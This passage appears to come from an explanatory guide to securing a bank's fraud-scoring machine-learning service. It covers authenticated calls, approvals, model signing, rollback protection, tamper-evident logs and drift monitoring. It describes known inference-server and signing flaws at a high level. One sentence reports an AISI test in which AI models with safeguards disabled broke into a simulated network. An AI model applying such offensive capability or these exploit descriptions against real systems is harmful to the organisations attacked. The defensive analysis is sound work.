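Limits on cards and attempts restrain only fraudsters who reach the scoring service through ordinary payments. Someone who could call the service directly could request thousands of scores without using a stolen card, and anyone able to change it could let fraud through without learning how the model works.

Calling the service and changing it need separate controls. The example bank's payment software requests a score a million times a day, so other software has to check each request. The bank changes its models, thresholds and rules far less often, so people have time to review each change. The accounts that request scores should not be able to change anything. Someone who stole one of these accounts could then see scores but could not raise the threshold and let through the 700 frauds that the bank flags each day.

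### An authenticated scoring call

A scoring call starts with a connection protected by TLS, the protocol that secures websites. Ordinarily, only the server presents a certificate, a file that links its name to a public key. In mutual TLS, the bank's software presents one too, and each side proves that it holds the private key that matches its certificate.

The reliability of a certificate depends on the authority that issued it. In *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (internet standard RFC 8705), Campbell, Bradley and colleagues warn that an attacker might get a certificate in a client's name from a different authority that the server also accepts. They recommend accepting only a few authorities with suitable rules for issuing certificates.

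The bank's software next obtains an access token, a short-lived digital pass, from an authorization server. An ordinary token works for anyone who has a copy, so a thief could take one from a log file and use it elsewhere. Under RFC 8705, the authorization server links the token to a hash (a short calculated fingerprint) of the caller's certificate. When the bank requests a score, the scoring service calculates the hash of the certificate used on that connection and must refuse the request if it doesn't match the hash linked to the token. A copied token is therefore useless without the bank's private key. An intruder who controls the bank's own server can use both the token and the key, and can keep requesting new tokens until someone revokes the certificate.

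The comparison is harder when the TLS connection ends at a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests across several servers. The load balancer must then pass the certificate details to the scoring service, and RFC 8705 does not specify how to do this securely. If the service accepted those details from any machine, an intruder with a stolen token could supply the matching details without holding the private key. The service should accept them only from the load balancer, over an authenticated connection.

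The service then checks the caller's permissions. It might let a card-payment system request scores for one bank's cards, but not read past decisions or submit labels.

A request that passes all these checks could still be a replay (a copy of an earlier request). To prevent this, the bank adds a timestamp and a nonce (a random value used only once) and signs them together with the payment details. The service might refuse any request whose timestamp is more than 30 seconds from its own clock or whose nonce it has already received. It would then have to store each nonce for about a minute, which means holding roughly 700 at a time at the example bank's average rate. All copies of the service need to share the stored nonces, because an attacker could otherwise replay the request to a different server.

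TLS blocks most replays on the connection. The nonce protects against someone who copies requests after the load balancer has decrypted them. Without it, an attacker who replayed one €20 purchase 30 times could make the card appear to have made 30 payments in an hour, and the bank might refuse the cardholder's next one. Legitimate clients also have to repeat requests when a response goes missing. Each retry should use a new nonce but the same payment number, so that the service counts the payment once.

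### What a forged response could do

Suppose the bank holds payments that score above 0.8, and a €4,000 transfer scores 0.93. If an attacker changes the score to 0.05 on its way back, the transfer passes without an alert. Changing a score from 0.05 to 0.93 would instead hold up an honest customer's payment.

A signature on the score alone would not prevent this. The attacker could save a genuine signed score of 0.05 for a €12 purchase and return it as the answer for the €4,000 transfer. The service's response therefore needs to include the request's nonce and a hash of the payment details, signed together with the score. The bank's software checks that the nonce and hash match the request it sent.

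If they do not match, the bank should treat the score as missing. An attacker who can corrupt responses can then cause an outage but cannot choose the score. However, if the bank allows transfers when scores are missing, the €4,000 transfer still goes through.

### What authentication cannot stop

Authentication identifies the bank requesting a score but does not show whether the person making the payment is honest. A transfer made with a stolen password arrives over the same connection, with the same valid certificate, as the customer's own transfers. Card testing and other probing through real payments would also pass every check.

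A signed request can still contain false information. If an intruder at the bank marked every device as familiar, the vendor would receive correctly authenticated requests and return scores that were too low. An authenticated caller can also request far more scores than it needs, which only request limits can control.

### Approving changes

Separation of duties means no one person can both make a change and put it into use. One analyst might propose a new threshold, and a colleague would have to approve it before the deployment software installed it. Investigators should not be able to edit thresholds or the stored training data. Each approval has to cover one exact version of the change, because otherwise the author could edit it after approval. A file signature can enforce this.

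The second person also needs to see what the change would do. A rule that exempts one merchant from scoring may look harmless in code. Suppose the bank tests it on last week's payments and finds that it would have removed 40 alerts, 30 of them for real frauds. Usually only about 23% of alerts are for real frauds, so the approver would have good reason to refuse.

Two-person approval does not stop two colleagues who collude, or an approver who accepts everything without reading it. It also does not cover changes made outside the approval process. An approval process limited to models and thresholds would not have covered the database change behind Cloudflare's outage. People also could not have approved a new feature file every five minutes. They can instead approve the program that builds such files, and software can reject any file that exceeds set limits.

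Labels are also too numerous for a second investigator to approve every one. The example bank has 3,000 verdicts a day, but its team has only 600 spare reviews. A random 5% sample would need 150. If a corrupt investigator marked 19 frauds a day as legitimate, the chance of at least one appearing in the sample would be about 62% on the first day and about 95% within three days. The second investigator would still have to recognise the fraud. Bulk changes to stored labels can do more damage, but they are rare enough for the bank to require approval for every one.

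Engineers need a faster way to make changes in an emergency. If scoring stopped at night and the example bank failed open, waiting half an hour for a second approver would let through about 15 frauds that the service would normally flag. The bank can give the engineer on duty an emergency account that works for an hour and alerts other staff as soon as anyone uses it. The account should allow only a few actions agreed in advance, such as restoring the last working version, and a colleague should review its use the next day. The engineer also needs to be able to log in to the account when the bank's normal identity service has failed.

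### Keeping client banks apart

A vendor that scores payments for several banks has to stop each bank from seeing or affecting the others' data. The service should identify the caller from its certificate and token, never from a bank number in the request, because the caller could change that number. It can then select that bank's payment histories, thresholds and rules.

Mistakes in shared storage can still mix up clients' data. Suppose two banks each give a payment the number 48213. If the vendor stored recent scores under the payment number alone, one bank could receive the other's score. The check that ties a response to its request would stop the bank from using that score, but the vendor would already have disclosed it.

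Separate databases and encryption keys for each client limit how much one mistake can expose. Separate servers cost more, but they also stop one bank's surge of requests from slowing down the rest. Neither helps much if one employee's account can change every client's settings, so the vendor should restrict most staff accounts to one client at a time.

Completely separating the banks' data would weaken fraud detection, because the vendor could no longer link attempts spread across several banks. As a compromise, the vendor can share a summary, such as the number of banks that have refused a card in the last hour, without naming the banks or their customers. A model trained on every client's labels is harder to separate. One bank's wrong labels can affect the scores all the others receive, and access controls will not prevent this because the bank has permission to submit labels.

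### Why a private network is not enough

A scoring service needs authentication even if only machines on the firm's private network can reach it. Without authentication, an attacker who takes over one of those machines, which could be an employee's laptop, can call the service.

Flaws in inference servers, the software that loads a model and answers prediction requests, make such an intruder more dangerous. Triton, made by the chip company NVIDIA, is a widely used inference server. NVIDIA has reported that American Express used Triton to run a fraud model within a two-millisecond limit. NVIDIA's *Bring Receipts* describes a template for detecting card fraud that combines XGBoost with the same server, now called Dynamo-Triton.

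According to Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* (August 2025), an attacker who could reach a Triton server might combine three flaws to take control of it without logging in. The attacker could then steal models, read financial data or alter the model's answers. NVIDIA released a fix in version 25.07, almost 12 weeks after Wiz reported the problem. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (August 2025) described two more flaws that would let a remote attacker crash the service, leaving a bank without fraud scores.

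Login checks on the server can also fail. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) records a way to bypass authentication in every Triton version before 26.03, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47481* (2026) lists another bypass, published in July 2026, with a severity of 6.5. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of the first bypass when it became public. These records are good evidence that an intruder could get past the login checks, but not that anyone has done so at a bank.

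Other inference servers accepted data over their internal connections without authentication and unpacked it in a way that could let the sender run programs on the server. The Hacker News (2025) traces the problem to a flaw in Meta's Llama framework, which the security company Oligo later found repeated in five other projects. Oligo reports that three of the five had fixed it by June 2025, while Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable and the fixes to SGLang were incomplete. In July 2026, CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, published six unpatched flaws in SGLang. Attackers could exploit most of them without logging in, and one could disclose the server's access keys. SGLang mainly runs language models, so these flaws matter more to a bank that uses such models to investigate alerts than to a bank that only scores payments with decision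 trees.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and the models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

A safer design puts a gateway in front of the inference server. The gateway authenticates callers and rejects requests of an unusual size or format, while a firewall blocks every other route for requesting scores. Engineers load new models through a separate, restricted connection. For SGLang, CERT/CC similarly recommends segmenting the network and disabling unused functions. The gateway can also have flaws, and a harmful request that looks normal may still get through, so the bank also has to install fixes quickly.

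Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. A rushed update could change the fraud scores. A bank can reduce this risk by updating one server first and comparing its scores with those from the others.

### When authentication causes an outage

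Each check in a scoring call can also block legitimate requests. If the example bank let its certificate expire, about 41,700 payments an hour could go without a score even though the model still worked. The failure might begin some time after the certificate expires, because software usually checks a certificate when it opens a connection, and banks keep connections open to save time. A certificate that expired on Saturday might cause no trouble until engineers restarted the servers on Monday, and they might then waste time looking for a fault in the restart.

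Campbell and colleagues point out that renewing a certificate invalidates the tokens tied to the old one, so the bank's software has to request new tokens and try again. If the bank replaced the certificates on all its servers at once, the burst of requests could overload the authorization server. It is safer to replace them one server at a time, well before the old certificates expire.

The effect of an authorization-server failure depends on how the scoring service checks tokens. If it asks the authorization server about every token, scoring stops immediately. If it can verify tokens itself, existing ones work until they expire. If tokens last an hour, as in an example in RFC 8705, and the bank's software renews each one halfway through, scoring would continue for at least 30 minutes after the failure. With five-minute tokens, it might continue for only two and a half minutes. But longer-lived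 tokens also give an intruder more time to use a stolen one, and a service that verifies tokens itself may not discover that a token has been cancelled.

An inaccurate clock can also cause an outage. If the service refused requests whose timestamps were off by more than 30 seconds, it would refuse every request from a bank whose clock was a minute slow.

The scoring service should not accept unauthenticated requests when these checks stop working, because an attacker could then get in by disabling the authorization server. The bank should treat the scores as missing and switch to its fallback model. That model needs a separate way to authenticate, or one expired certificate could disable both.

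### Which controls firms have made public

Visa and Socure, a company that sells identity and risk checks, publish some of their requirements for outside callers.

| Connection | Caller's certificate | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Visa, VisaNet Connect for issuers | Required | Encryption of each message |
| Visa, Visa Direct for Card | Required, issued by Visa | Username, password and encryption of each message |
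| Visa, Intelligent Data Exchange | Required unless the caller uses an API key and a token called X-Pay-Token | Encryption of each message |
| Socure | Optional | Access token |

Of the three Visa connections, the Intelligent Data Exchange is the closest to fraud scoring. It receives data from outside providers, and Visa lists it among its fraud products for card payments. Encrypting each message separately protects payment details even after a load balancer has ended the TLS connection. Socure's *mTLS Integration (Optional)* describes a load balancer that rejects callers without a valid certificate. The service still checks the tokens of the callers that get through.

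These documents are good evidence that financial firms use mutual TLS between organisations, but not of how they protect connections inside their own networks. RFC 8705 defines certificate-bound tokens but does not show that any particular scoring service uses them. Nonces, signed responses, two-person approval, emergency accounts and separation between client banks are also recommended here, but there is no public evidence of how any named firm applies them to fraud scoring. A bank that buys scores can ask its vendor to demonstrate these controls, for example by trying to install a threshold change with only one approval.

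## Signing and checking models, feature files and rules

Approving a change protects the service only if the servers load the approved version. An artifact is any file the service loads to make decisions, including model weights, feature definitions, preprocessing code, thresholds and rules. Someone who can write to the bank's file storage could replace an artifact after its approval. Hashes and digital signatures let the servers detect the replacement before using it.

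### Hashes and digital signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character fingerprint called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A server can therefore check its copy of a model by hashing it and comparing the result with the hash the bank recorded when it built the model.

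An intruder who can replace the model may also be able to replace a hash stored next to it. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, adds that a matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, not that it was the right file to begin with.

A digital signature solves the first problem. The bank creates a private key and a matching public key. Its signing software uses the private key to calculate a signature from the file's hash, and every scoring server holds the public key, which can check signatures but not make them. An intruder who controls the storage can swap the model but cannot produce a valid signature for the new one.

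### From training to loading

When the example bank finishes training a model, a build program gathers the model and the other files the service needs. It writes a manifest listing each file and its hash, signs the manifest and stores everything together. Before a scoring server loads the release, it checks the manifest's signature, hashes its own copies of the files and compares each hash with the one listed. If any hash differs or a file is missing, the server rejects the whole release and keeps its current version.

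*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It also recommends checking the signature just before the server loads the model into memory, since a check at download misses later changes. The server should read each file once and load the same bytes it has hashed. If it read the file again from disk, an intruder could swap the file between the two reads. These checks run when a server loads a release, so they add nothing to the time each payment takes.

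### What the manifest has to cover

A signature protects only the files that the manifest lists.

| Item | What an intruder could do if the manifest left it out |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Install a model that passes chosen frauds |
| Feature schema (the names, types and order of the inputs) | Swap two inputs, such as account age and payment count |
| Preprocessing code | Set the payment count to zero for chosen cards |
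| Thresholds | Raise the threshold so that fraud passes |
| Rules | Exempt a merchant or account from scoring |
| Training-data version | Hide which data the model learned from |

Suppose the bank signs its model but keeps its alert threshold of 0.80 in a separate, unsigned file. An intruder raises the threshold to 0.94. The model's signature is still valid and its scores are still correct, but a fraudulent €4,000 transfer that scores 0.93 now passes without an alert.

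If each file is signed separately, an intruder can also combine validly signed files that don't belong together. Suppose a new model gives typical frauds a score of 0.6 where the old one gave 0.9, so the bank lowers its threshold, perhaps from 0.80 to 0.50. An intruder could then put the old threshold file beside the new model, and the system would miss most fraud even though both signatures are valid. A single signed manifest specifies which versions of the files must be used together, as well as the contents of each file.

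The training-data version does not affect any score. If the bank later discovers poisoned labels, the record shows which models learned from them.

### The OpenSSF specification and Sigstore

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for model signatures in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that contains the manifest and one signature over all of it. The format works with any type of model, and a bank can use its existing keys and certificates. The specification reserves space for extra details such as training-data sources, but support for these was still in development at launch. A bank can get the same protection by putting the training-data version in a small text file and listing that file in the manifest.

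The format also works with Sigstore, an open-source system that removes the need to guard a signing key for years. The signer, either a person or an automated training job, proves its identity through a login provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties this identity to a temporary key. The signer signs the model and discards the key. Servers can later use a timestamp or an entry in a permanent log to confirm that the model was signed while the certificate was valid. Firms can also monitor the log for unexpected signatures.

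The public log could show outsiders when a bank updates its fraud model. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the page for the software that implements the format, describes using a private copy of Sigstore or keys held in special hardware instead.

That software is still young. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025. The developers call it stable, but the package page for version 1.1.1, released that October, still labels it "alpha". According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0.1 fixed a bug that made the command-line tool report success even when verification had failed. A bank can test for such bugs by changing one character in a copy of a signed model and confirming that a test server refuses it. Version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore files that are in the model's folder but not in the manifest. With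 that option on, the check would pass a folder containing an unsigned threshold file.

NVIDIA is the best-documented adopter. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also names Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, but describes that work as an experiment. Red Hat's *rh model signing* describes the tool as a technology preview. Sigstore itself is more established, and its *Cosign v3 is now available* lists the software repositories PyPI, Homebrew and Maven Central among its users. These adopters distribute software or models to the public, and none is a bank protecting a fraud model, so they are evidence that the tools work but not that banks use them.

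Signing systems have security flaws too. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* (December 2026) describes how an attacker with one stolen login token could have kept making valid Sigstore signatures indefinitely. Sigstore accepted a defective public key for which one fixed signature matches every file, and its handling of timestamps let the attacker's certificate keep working after it expired. Chainguard, which sells security software, reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-49478* records a separate flaw in Fulcio, the part of Sigstore that issues certificates. A bank that runs its own copy of Sigstore has to install such fixes itself.

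### Files that run code when opened

Some model files can run code as soon as a server loads them. Python's pickle format, long common in machine learning, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions. An attacker who gets a fraud-scoring server to load a malicious pickle file can take control of the server.

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a `weights_only` setting meant to restrict loading to the model's numbers. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces a report by the researcher Ji'an Zhou, who found that a malicious file could run commands even with the setting on. PyTorch's own documentation had treated the setting as safe, so users who followed it were exposed too. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists version 2.5.1 and earlier as affected.

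Safer formats contain only data. For example, Safetensors stores a neural network's weights with their names and dimensions, and XGBoost can save its trees as JSON, a plain text format. Opening such a file should not run any code, although the program that opens it can have bugs. These formats do not protect against harmful numbers in the model, and preprocessing code is still executable whatever format the weights use.

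Servers should check a file's signature before opening it, even to read its version number, because a malicious pickle would run before the server could reject it. A pickle with a valid signature may still be malicious, since an intruder may have misused the signing key. CoSAI suggests that a firm's loading policy can refuse all pickle files, regardless of who signed them.

### Protecting and revoking keys

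A bank that uses long-lived keys can keep them in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures without releasing the private key. An intruder then cannot copy the key but may still be able to get the device to sign a malicious model. Software repositories have the same problem, because a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same repository signature as a genuine one (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, avoids part of this risk by building packages from source on its own machines before signing them. A bank can similarly let the device sign only models from its production training system.

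Provenance records help to enforce this. They are signed statements that identify the code and the automated job that produced a file, for example. Servers have to check a record's content as well as its signature. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes a flaw in npm, a repository of JavaScript software. Npm identified each trusted source by its name on the code-hosting site GitHub. If the owner renamed the source, anyone could claim the old name and publish malicious updates, with valid provenance records that named the attacker's source. A server that accepted any valid record would have installed those updates, but one that also required the expected source's permanent number would have refused them.

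Keys can be weak from the start. Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026) reports that eight certificates from an Indian certificate company had private keys with values below 256, so anyone could find them by trying at most 256 values. Two of the certificates were for signing software. A faulty script had created weak keys alongside proper ones, and staff chose the weak ones because the labels looked similar. Nobody reported the problem for more than 17 months. An automatic strength test before first use would probably have helped, but locking the keys in secure hardware would not.

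Once a key is compromised, the bank has to revoke it by telling every server to stop accepting its signatures. Chrome and Firefox blocked the eMudhra certificates on the day of the report, but some devices and applications cannot reliably detect a revocation. A bank controls its own scoring servers, so it can send them a list of revoked keys and raise an alarm if any server's copy is more than a day old.

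Revoking a key can also cause an outage. If the bank revoked the only key that had signed its current model, every server that restarted would fail to load the model. The bank therefore needs a second signing key whose public half is already on the servers, so that it can re-sign the current and fallback models before it revokes the first key.

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a system that keeps a model encrypted until the receiving computer proves that it meets the owner's conditions. The system checks for revoked certificates, but it cannot distinguish an authorised key from one that an attacker has extracted from the hardware if nobody has reported the theft.

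### Reinstalling an old model

An old model's signature stays valid after the bank replaces the model. A fraudster who had learned to evade last year's model could have an accomplice inside the bank reinstall it, and every hash and signature would match.

This kind of attack, called a rollback, also threatens ordinary computers. Help Net Security's *No one knows how many old shims can still bypass UEFI Secure* (2026) describes eleven old versions of the shim, a small signed program that runs when many computers start up. An attacker could copy one onto a fully updated computer and use it to load software that current rules block. These versions remained trusted until Microsoft revoked them in June 2026, although a fix for one of their flaws had existed for almost ten years. The expiry of Microsoft's certificate later that month would not have stopped them, because computers do not check the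 expiry date when they verify these programs.

To prevent rollback, the bank puts a version number in the signed manifest, and each server refuses any version below a set minimum. The minimum has to be stored where the account that installs models cannot change it. If the current model is version 42 and the minimum is 41, engineers can still quickly return to version 41 after a bad release, but last year's model will not load. If they need an older model, they can approve it again and sign it as version 43.

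An intruder could also keep servers on an old model by blocking updates. The Update Framework, a design that Sigstore uses to distribute new verification keys, counters this with expiry dates on its signed lists. For a fraud model, raising an alarm at expiry is safer than stopping the server, because an old model still catches some fraud.

### Checks for authentic but faulty files

A signature shows that a file has not changed since someone with the key signed it. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A bank can sign a poisoned model without knowing it. An authentic file can also be malformed, as Cloudflare's oversized feature file was.

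The simplest further check compares the file's structure with fixed limits. Software can confirm that each feature appears once and has the right type, that the file is small enough for the server to handle, and that the threshold is within an agreed range, such as 0.60 to 0.90. The duplicate features in Cloudflare's file would have failed this check, but a threshold changed from 0.80 to 0.89 would pass because it is still within the range.

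As a second check, the build program scores 1,000 past payments and records the results in the manifest, and each server has to reproduce those scores before it accepts live traffic. If a server's scores differ, it may have another version of a software library or process a feature differently. This check cannot detect a poisoned model, which gives the same bad scores on every machine.

The bank measures recall and precision on its trusted test set to look for poisoning or a poor model. The number of frauds in the set limits how small a drop in recall the bank can detect. If true recall is 70%, measured recall will usually fall by chance between 61% and 79% if the set contains 100 frauds, and between 67% and 73% if it contains 1,000. The bank also needs to sign the test set, since an intruder who could edit it could make a bad model pass.

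Staged release limits the damage from faults that the checks miss. The new model first scores live payments without affecting them, then decides payments on 1% of cards, then 10%, and finally all cards. Assigning models by card instead of by payment stops a fraudster from reaching the more lenient model by retrying the same card.

At 1%, the example bank expects 30 alerts a day from the new model. If the model were stuck on safe scores, the bank would need nearly four hours without an alert to be 99% sure that this was not chance, assuming that alerts normally arrive evenly. In that time it would miss about one fraud it would normally flag, compared with about 117 if it had released the model to everyone. At 10%, it could be equally sure in 22 minutes.

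A gradual loss of quality takes much longer to find. Only about ten frauds a day fall within the 1%, so a drop in recall from 70% to 50% means catching five a day instead of seven. Over a week, the bank would catch 35 of 70 frauds instead of 49. That difference would be noticeable, but many of the labels needed to see it take a week or more to arrive. To detect such a drop, a bank has to hold each stage for longer, which also delays the benefit of a better model.

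### Signing rules that change quickly

When a new type of fraud appears, analysts may need to add a rule within minutes. Signing a small file takes a fraction of a second. Most of the delay comes from testing and approval, which the bank can shorten for low-risk changes.

A bank can give urgent rules their own file and signing key. The main manifest lists that key and the limits on what its rules can do, and the servers enforce those limits. An urgent rule might be allowed to hold payments or send them for review, but never to exempt a payment from scoring or raise a threshold. The bank could also cap the rules at 500 extra alerts a day, within its investigators' spare capacity of 600 reviews, and have each rule expire after 24 hours unless a second person approves it.

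With these limits, one analyst can respond to a new scam without waiting for the full release process. Someone who stole the key could put as many as 500 legitimate payments a day on hold but could not let any fraud through. The rule file also needs a version number and a list of the model versions it works with. Without the version number, an intruder could bring back older rules.

The same approach suits files that a program rebuilds every few minutes. An automatic signer signs malformed files along with good ones, so the server's limits on size and content matter more than the signature.

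### When verification fails

If a new release fails its checks, the server should keep using the last version that passed. Engineers call this failing stale. The bank loses the improvements in the new release but continues to score payments. A server that has just restarted has no version in memory, so it needs a verified earlier copy on its own disk. If that copy fails the checks too, the bank must use its fallback model.

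The pattern of failures can help staff find the cause. If one server rejects a release that the others accept, its copy is probably damaged, although someone may have tampered with that server. If every server rejects it, the fault is more likely in the signing, the shared storage or the keys. Staff should keep the rejected files, since deleting them could destroy evidence of an attack.

Verification can also fail because another system is unavailable. Sigstore's newer tools can check signatures offline, so a bank can store the proof with each release and avoid contacting Sigstore's log when a server restarts. Signing a new release still requires the log. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* warns that the operators will shut down the 2025 log after they introduce its replacement, and advises against building the log's address into systems that are hard to update. A bank that ignored this advice could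 be unable to sign a new model, though its current one would keep working.

Engineers under pressure to restore service may want to turn verification off. An intruder could alter a model, damage its signature, and wait for someone to load the model unchecked. Even the emergency account should therefore not be able to skip the check.

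## Logging decisions and noticing faults

The bank needs to log each decision and track measurements that prompt staff to look at the logs, because signature checks cannot reveal a broken feature or a model trained on wrong labels.

### The record of one decision

Suppose a customer asks why the bank held a €4,000 transfer. Staff can reconstruct the decision if the bank kept the following details.

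| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier and time | 48213, 14:02:07 | Matches the record to the payment |
| Feature values | Amount €4,000, new recipient, no payments in the last hour | Lets staff run the model again |
| Artifact versions | Release 42, urgent rules 7 | Identifies the model, code and rules |
| Score | 0.93 | Shows what the model returned |
| Threshold | 0.80 | Shows why the score led to a hold |
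| Fallback used | None | Shows which model answered |
| Outcome | Held | Shows what happened to the payment |
| Investigator's verdict | Legitimate | Supplies the label |

To investigate a logged score of 0.93, an engineer can load the model release that produced it, release 42, and enter the stored feature values. If the score comes out different, the fault is probably in the software that ran the model. If the score is the same, the engineer can compare the feature values with the customer's payment history. A feature that recorded no payments in the last hour is broken if the history shows 19. The bank has to store the values that the service used, because recalculating them later would hide the fault.

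*ChequeMark* (2026), a paper on fraud in cheque deposits, recommends including the model version in every prediction log so that staff can trace an old score to the model that produced it. The researchers had not yet deployed this part of their design.

The verdict arrives after the decision, so the bank should record it in a new entry with the same request identifier and leave the original entry unchanged. Staff can then see what the bank knew when it made the decision.

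### Linking entries with hashes

An employee who helped a fraudster might later change "held" to "passed" in the log, or delete the entry. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so such a change leaves a trace:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, ‖ joins the two, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The first entry uses a fixed starting value. If someone alters record 500, its hash no longer matches the one used in entry 501. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small working version with a program that recalculates the whole chain and reports the first mismatch.

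Someone with full control of the log can still alter record 500 and recalculate every later hash. They can also remove the newest entries without detection, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening genetic designs, has both weaknesses unless a second party keeps a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries. If the example bank sent these two values to an outside firm every hour, an intruder could rewrite at most about the last hour's entries without detection.

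Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes an older method that protects entries between those checks. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine gets only the current key and cannot derive the earlier keys needed to forge earlier entries. The intruder can still delete those entries, but a trusted machine will detect the gap at its next check. The method cannot protect anything the machine writes after the takeover.

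All these schemes depend on someone checking the log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, argue that a log nobody audits is not tamper-evident, and they made audits much more efficient. An ordinary chain might need 800 MB of data to prove that one entry belongs to a log of 80 million, about 80 days of payments at the example bank. Their design combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash covers the whole log. A proof needs only a few hashes from each level of this tree, and their prototype produced a 3 KB proof.

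A dishonest operator could still show one version of the log to the bank's auditor and another to its regulator. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording the actions of AI agents, has independent witnesses sign each checkpoint, which makes it hard to maintain two versions.

Hashes also cannot recover an entry that never reached the log. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) points out that an administrator could delay or omit entries before the log protects them. It proposes making the approval decision itself on a blockchain, a shared record that several parties have to agree on, but accepts that simpler logs may suit less hostile settings. A bank can also find many missing entries by comparing the log with its separate record of payments.

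### The population stability index

Banks often check whether scores or features have changed by using the population stability index. It compares the share of payments in each band of values with the share expected from an earlier period:

index = sum of (actual − expected) × ln(actual ÷ expected)

Here, ln is the natural logarithm. By convention, an index value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a large one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the index as the most widely used measure of its kind in credit scoring.

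It is a poor way to monitor fraud alerts. Suppose the example bank uses two score bands, one on each side of the threshold, and its alerts double from 0.3% to 0.6% of payments.

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.003 × ln(0.006 ÷ 0.003) = 0.00208 |
| Below the threshold | 99.7% | 99.4% | −0.003 × ln(0.994 ÷ 0.997) = 0.00001 |
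| Total | | | 0.0021 |

The result is about one-fiftieth of the warning level, even though the investigators could not keep up with 6,000 alerts a day. The index would not reach 0.1 until alerts rose to about 41,000 a day. The index is just as insensitive to a fall. If alerts dropped from 3,000 a day to one, it would be only 0.024. With no alerts at all, it would be infinite, a flaw that du Pisanie and colleagues note for any empty band.

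A direct count reveals the doubling at once. In an average hour, the bank would have 250 alerts instead of 125, whereas chance alone would usually change the count by no more than about 20 either way. Payments also vary with the time of day and the day of the week, so the bank should compare each hour with the same hour and weekday in previous weeks.

The index works better for features, where a fault can move a large share of payments from one band to another. Suppose the count of a card's payments in the last hour is normally zero for 60% of payments, and a fault raises that share to 99%. The index would be about 1.6, well above the level that marks a large change.

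Small samples cause the opposite problem, false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, repeatedly drew samples from an unchanged set of census records, so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days of the test. With 200 records, it did so on fewer than two days on average, and with larger samples almost never. A bank could therefore use the index on all its payments together, but not on the payments of a single shop with 50 sales a day.

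Standard statistical tests can be too sensitive for the volume of data a bank handles. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a change from 50% to 50.5% in the share of male customers was statistically significant in a sample of 100,000, though it would hardly matter to a lender. Testing many features also produces more false alarms. If a bank tested 100 features a day and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would get about five a day. Singh recommends stricter limits when a bank runs many tests, but his detailed results are weak evidence for this because they show the same number of false alarms with and without the stricter limits.

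### FICO's account of early 2020

A sudden rise in alerts may mean that fraud has increased or that honest customers have changed their habits. FICO, an American company that sells fraud-detection software, had to decide between these explanations early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when shopping moved online. When FICO described this to Reuters, 9,000 financial institutions were using its software to protect two billion cards.

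A shift to online shopping pushed up fraud scores on FICO's scale of 1 to 999, because online purchases had historically been more likely to be fraudulent. FICO said that, without a correction, its software would have led banks to refuse millions of legitimate purchases. Alarms alerted a team of 20 analysts, who monitor the systems constantly. Shopping habits were changing too fast to rebuild the model, so FICO advised American clients to review and reject only payments that scored above 900, up from 850.

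FICO said this spared clients from reviewing 67% of the legitimate payments above the old threshold. It also said that in the first six months of the pandemic, clients in the United States detected 25% more of total fraud than expected, and clients in the United Kingdom detected 60% more.

These figures come from the company that sells the software. Reuters reported no independent check of them and did not explain how FICO estimated the expected amount of fraud. A higher threshold cannot flag more fraud by itself, because every payment that scores above 900 also scores above 850. It could have given investigators more time for the riskiest cases, but the gains might also have come from changes in fraud or in the scores. The case is better evidence that analysts can respond to a shift before anyone retrains a model than it is of how much fraud they prevented.

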